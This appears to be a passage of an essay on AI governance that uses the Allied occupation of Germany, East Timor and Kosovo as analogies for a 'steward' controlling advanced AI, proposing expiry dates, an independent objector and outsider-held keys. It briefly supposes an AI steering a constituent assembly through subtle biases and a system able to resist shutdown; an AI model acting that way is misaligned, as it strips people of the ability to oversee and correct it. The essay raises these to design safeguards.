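Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, and the German armed forces surrendered on 8 May. His chosen successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, claimed to lead a government in the northern town of Flensburg, but it controlled very little. The Allies arrested its members on 23 May. On 5 June the American, Soviet, British and French commanders signed a declaration that Germany had no central government able to keep order or carry out their demands. In the text, which CVCE's *Allied Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany (5 June 1945)* (1945) reproduces, the four governments assumed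 "supreme authority", including the powers of every German state, city and local council. They would decide Germany's borders, and Germans had to obey their orders unconditionally, but they stated that they were not annexing the country.

The Allies had therefore helped create the vacancy they cited. They had good reasons not to leave a Nazi admiral in charge, but they could have looked for other Germans to form a government. In Japan, by contrast, they left the emperor and his ministers in office and ruled through them. When a trustee has removed the last claimant, someone else should also judge whether any claimant exists.

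Lawyers disagreed about the declaration's legal effect. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist then working in the United States, argued that the German state had ceased to exist and that sovereignty had passed to the four powers. Max Huber of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the American Secretary of State that a country's people keep their Hague and Geneva protections even after an unconditional surrender. From the 1950s, a school of German lawyers argued that the Allies had held German sovereignty only in trust while Germany had no government.

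The American military tribunal that tried Nazi judges and prosecutors at Nuremberg in 1947 held that the Hague limits had not bound the Allies since Germany's surrender. It reasoned that those limits apply to an invader facing a government that still exists and armies that are still fighting. It thought Germany's collapse had given the Allies "an imperative humanitarian duty of far wider scope" to reorganise government and industry and to encourage local democracy. On this reasoning, a trustee has fewer limits and more duties when there is no sovereign.

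Nazi defendants had used the more dangerous half of that reasoning. As the Nuernberg Military Tribunal recalled, Hermann Göring and others had claimed at the main Nuremberg trial that the rules of land warfare did not bind Germany in countries it had completely subjugated and absorbed. The judges rejected this defense without deciding whether total conquest could ever release a conqueror from those rules. The Allies had far better aims than Göring, but their legal argument still depended on there being nobody left to object, a condition that a conqueror can create.

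The absence of a German government that could object had lasting effects. At Potsdam in the summer of 1945, the Allies placed about a quarter of Germany's pre-war territory under Polish and Soviet administration. In the Soviet zone, the authorities confiscated large estates and businesses between 1945 and 1949. When Germany reunified in 1990, its two governments agreed that these confiscations could not be reversed, and the former owners' heirs later received only limited compensation. Some heirs complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in 2005 that it had no power to review the confiscations. The court described the post-war occupation as a special kind that had given the occupying forces powers of "sovereignty".

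### Building a recipient

The Allies rebuilt German politics from the local level up. Voters elected local councils in 1946 and state parliaments soon afterwards. On 1 July 1948 the three Western military governors instructed the minister-presidents, who headed the state governments, to convene an assembly to write a constitution for a West German state. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948), the constitution would need the governors' approval, and the Allies reserved several powers.

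The minister-presidents accepted the task but feared that a full constitution would make the division of Germany permanent. German History in Documents and Images' *The Koblenz Decisions of the West German Minister Presidents* (1948) records their counterproposals that a "parliamentary council" draft a provisional "basic law" and that the Allies set out their own powers in a detailed statute. The Americans and British objected, but the Germans got the council, the name "basic law" and the statute.

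Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents* describes the last steps. The council adopted the Basic Law on 8 May 1949, and the governors approved it four days later. There was no referendum. Bavaria's parliament voted against the text but accepted that it would bind Bavaria. The Allies kept control of foreign policy and could reject German laws. They ended the occupation of West Germany in 1955 and gave up their last rights over the country as a whole in March 1991, more than 45 years after the declaration.

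The Soviet Union also created the government to which it handed control. East Germany became a state in October 1949, but its people had no free national election until March 1990. Within months, the parliament they elected voted to join the Federal Republic, which suggests how little the government of 1949 had represented them.

A trustee can create a government to hand control to, but both German states resembled the powers that built them. West Germany was less compliant than East Germany because of arrangements that others could copy. The minister-presidents owed their posts to elected parliaments, so they could argue with the governors without losing their jobs. They had the trustees' remaining powers set down in writing. The Basic Law provided for its own replacement by a constitution that the German people would freely adopt. The weak point was the requirement for the governors' approval,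 which gave the trustees a veto over the body that was supposed to succeed them.

A trustee may have to call the first meeting because nobody else can, but it should not choose who attends, approve what they decide or judge whether the population is ready for sovereignty. Southey describes the Board of Peace in Gaza as a "gatekeeper" that decides if and when the population is ready. UNTAET, by contrast, was preparing East Timor for an independence that its people had already chosen.

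A steward that controls advanced AI could also use it to shape its successor. Delegates to a founding assembly would probably use the steward's AI for research and drafting, and small biases in thousands of answers could steer the result without anyone giving an order. The delegates would need advisers and software that are independent of the steward. Outsiders could also check whether the assembly has ever refused the steward something it wanted. If it hasn't, its agreement with the steward is weak evidence of independence.

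### Candidates to receive control of AI

**National governments** could take over soonest. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the only current institution that can offer a democratic mandate, constitutional accountability and legal continuity together. But it warns that states often lack the technical ability to use their authority, and that many in the Global South depend on infrastructure they do not control. A larger problem is that a steward's decisions would affect people everywhere. If the company's home government took control, most of those people would still have a ruler they could not remove. Dividing control among all governments would avoid this, but some of them would use their share against their own citizens.

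**The United Nations** includes nearly every state, and in East Timor it governed a country and then left. But its members are governments, so people whose governments ignore them would have no voice. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto Security Council decisions. The UN also housed families beside a lead smelter in Kosovo, and those families would have reason to doubt that it can be held to account.

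**A new worldwide constituent body** would be the only candidate chosen specifically to decide the permanent arrangements, as East Timor's Constituent Assembly was. It should dissolve once it has done so, whereas the East Timorese assembly became the country's first parliament without a new election. But somebody must first allocate the seats. If 1,000 seats were allocated by population, India and China would have about 350 between them and Iceland would have none. Giving every country the same number of seats would give an Icelander thousands of times the voting weight of an Indian. Many countries also could not hold a free election for their delegates. Whoever writes these rules will largely determine the outcome, so the steward must not write them.

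**Future people** have a strong moral claim, because a permanent decision about AI could affect far more unborn people than living ones. But they cannot take control, and nobody can check whether someone who claims to speak for them is right about what they want. It therefore makes more sense to treat them as beneficiaries than as recipients of control. A steward can respect their claim by leaving important choices open.

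**Dispersal among many holders** would end the steward's special position instead of passing it on. Rost draws on theories of government with many centres of authority, which value its diversity, spare capacity and room for experiment, and notes that a single authority would reduce all three. The danger is that a few holders could do great harm with some capabilities, and a steward cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Control could also concentrate again if one holder had far more computing power than the rest.

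No candidate is fit to take control of everything, but control can be divided among several recipients. A system that reads X-rays could go to every hospital that wants it. National governments could take charge of the services their own citizens depend on, provided the citizens can vote those governments out. A system that can design a dangerous virus is too risky to distribute widely, and a joint international body with outside inspectors would probably be the least bad holder. Decisions that would bind everyone permanently should wait for a constituent body, even if that takes decades.

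### Substitutes for the displaced sovereign

While nobody is ready to receive control, other arrangements can do part of the displaced sovereign's work.

A dated record could replace the baseline. An independent office would list, on a fixed day, which services depend on the steward's AI, which decisions people can still refuse, and what governments can still do without the AI. Suppose 180 of a country's 200 hospitals could work for a month without the system on the first date, but only 30 could three years later. The country would have lost most of its ability to refuse the system, even though no one had formally agreed to give that up.

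The choice of date is political, as the UN found in Kosovo when Albanian judges would not accept its first baseline. The office should therefore fix the date before anyone becomes a steward. It should also repeat the survey every year, because AI changes too fast for one survey to stay useful. The record can keep the steward from claiming that things were always this way, although it cannot show whether a change was good.

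A **standing objector** could play the role of a government in exile. English law has long required a private trust to have somebody who can ask a court to enforce it. Charitable trusts are an exception because their beneficiaries may be the poor of a city or the public as a whole, so the attorney general can sue on their behalf. An objector for AI could likewise demand documents and take the steward to court without proving any personal loss.

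Attorneys general are an imperfect model because they have many other duties and answer to one government or electorate. The objector would need guaranteed funding and would need to be appointed by several countries, including some without a major AI developer. The steward must also have no power to change the objector's authority, because the UN mission in Kosovo used such power to remove itself from its ombudsperson's jurisdiction.

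The objector may also not understand what it is judging. Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must hold the power to override an AI authority, and must be able to use it with the abilities they have. The objector should therefore be able to act on simple grounds, such as a missing document or a change that cannot be undone. It could delay an urgent measure, such as the release of a vaccine, for only a few days, but could block an irreversible one until a court rules.

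A **fixed expiry date** is the hardest substitute to make work. The steward's special powers would end on a set day unless outsiders voted to extend them. The UN mission in East Timor had to be renewed, so one veto could have ended it, whereas the mission in Kosovo continues until the Security Council votes to end it, which one veto can prevent. A steward's powers should lapse by default, as in East Timor, and the voters should not be its investors or governments that depend on its taxes.

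If the powers lapse when they expire, no one has to receive them. The company could keep its models and sell its services, but it would lose any exemption from regulators and any right to change other people's systems. It would go back to being a company that customers can leave and governments can fine. This would restore the earlier state of affairs, which the dated record describes.

An end date for the steward's powers fails if nobody can manage without the steward when it arrives. Hospitals would ask for an extension, and voters would keep granting one. Essential services would have to practise running without the steward, perhaps for one week a year, and the outsiders should refuse to extend its powers if it has obstructed these trials. The end date also fails if the steward ignores it. Rost wants a shutdown power to be guaranteed technically as well as in law, for example by letting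 outsiders hold keys that the special access needs to keep working. Nobody knows whether such a guarantee would hold against a system capable of resisting it, so governments should insist on the keys before they grant the access.

### Whether to keep the word "trusteeship"

Critics could reply that these substitutes do not make the holder a trustee, because a trustee must eventually hand the property over or account for it to somebody else. If nobody can claim the property, the "trustee" is an owner with good intentions, and calling it a trustee mainly helps it avoid regulation. The holder can also postpone the handover indefinitely by finding that humanity is not ready. On this view, it would be more honest to call the arrangement private or state power and to regulate it or break it up.

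This criticism is right about a steward that only makes promises. The League of Nations' mandates identified the peoples they were meant to benefit, yet South Africa held Namibia for decades after the League dissolved. A steward with no named recipient would find it even easier to delay handing over control.

The best reply comes from charitable trusts. They bind their trustees even though no particular person can claim the money, because an outsider can take the trustees to court. Calling power a trust also denies that its holder owns it, and an owner would have no duty to give it back. The Allies held every power of government in Germany, but they had disclaimed annexation, so German lawyers could later argue that their state had survived and was owed its sovereignty back.

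When there is no one to hand control back to, a steward should therefore call its role trusteeship only if an outsider can enforce its duties and its power ends unless other people renew it.
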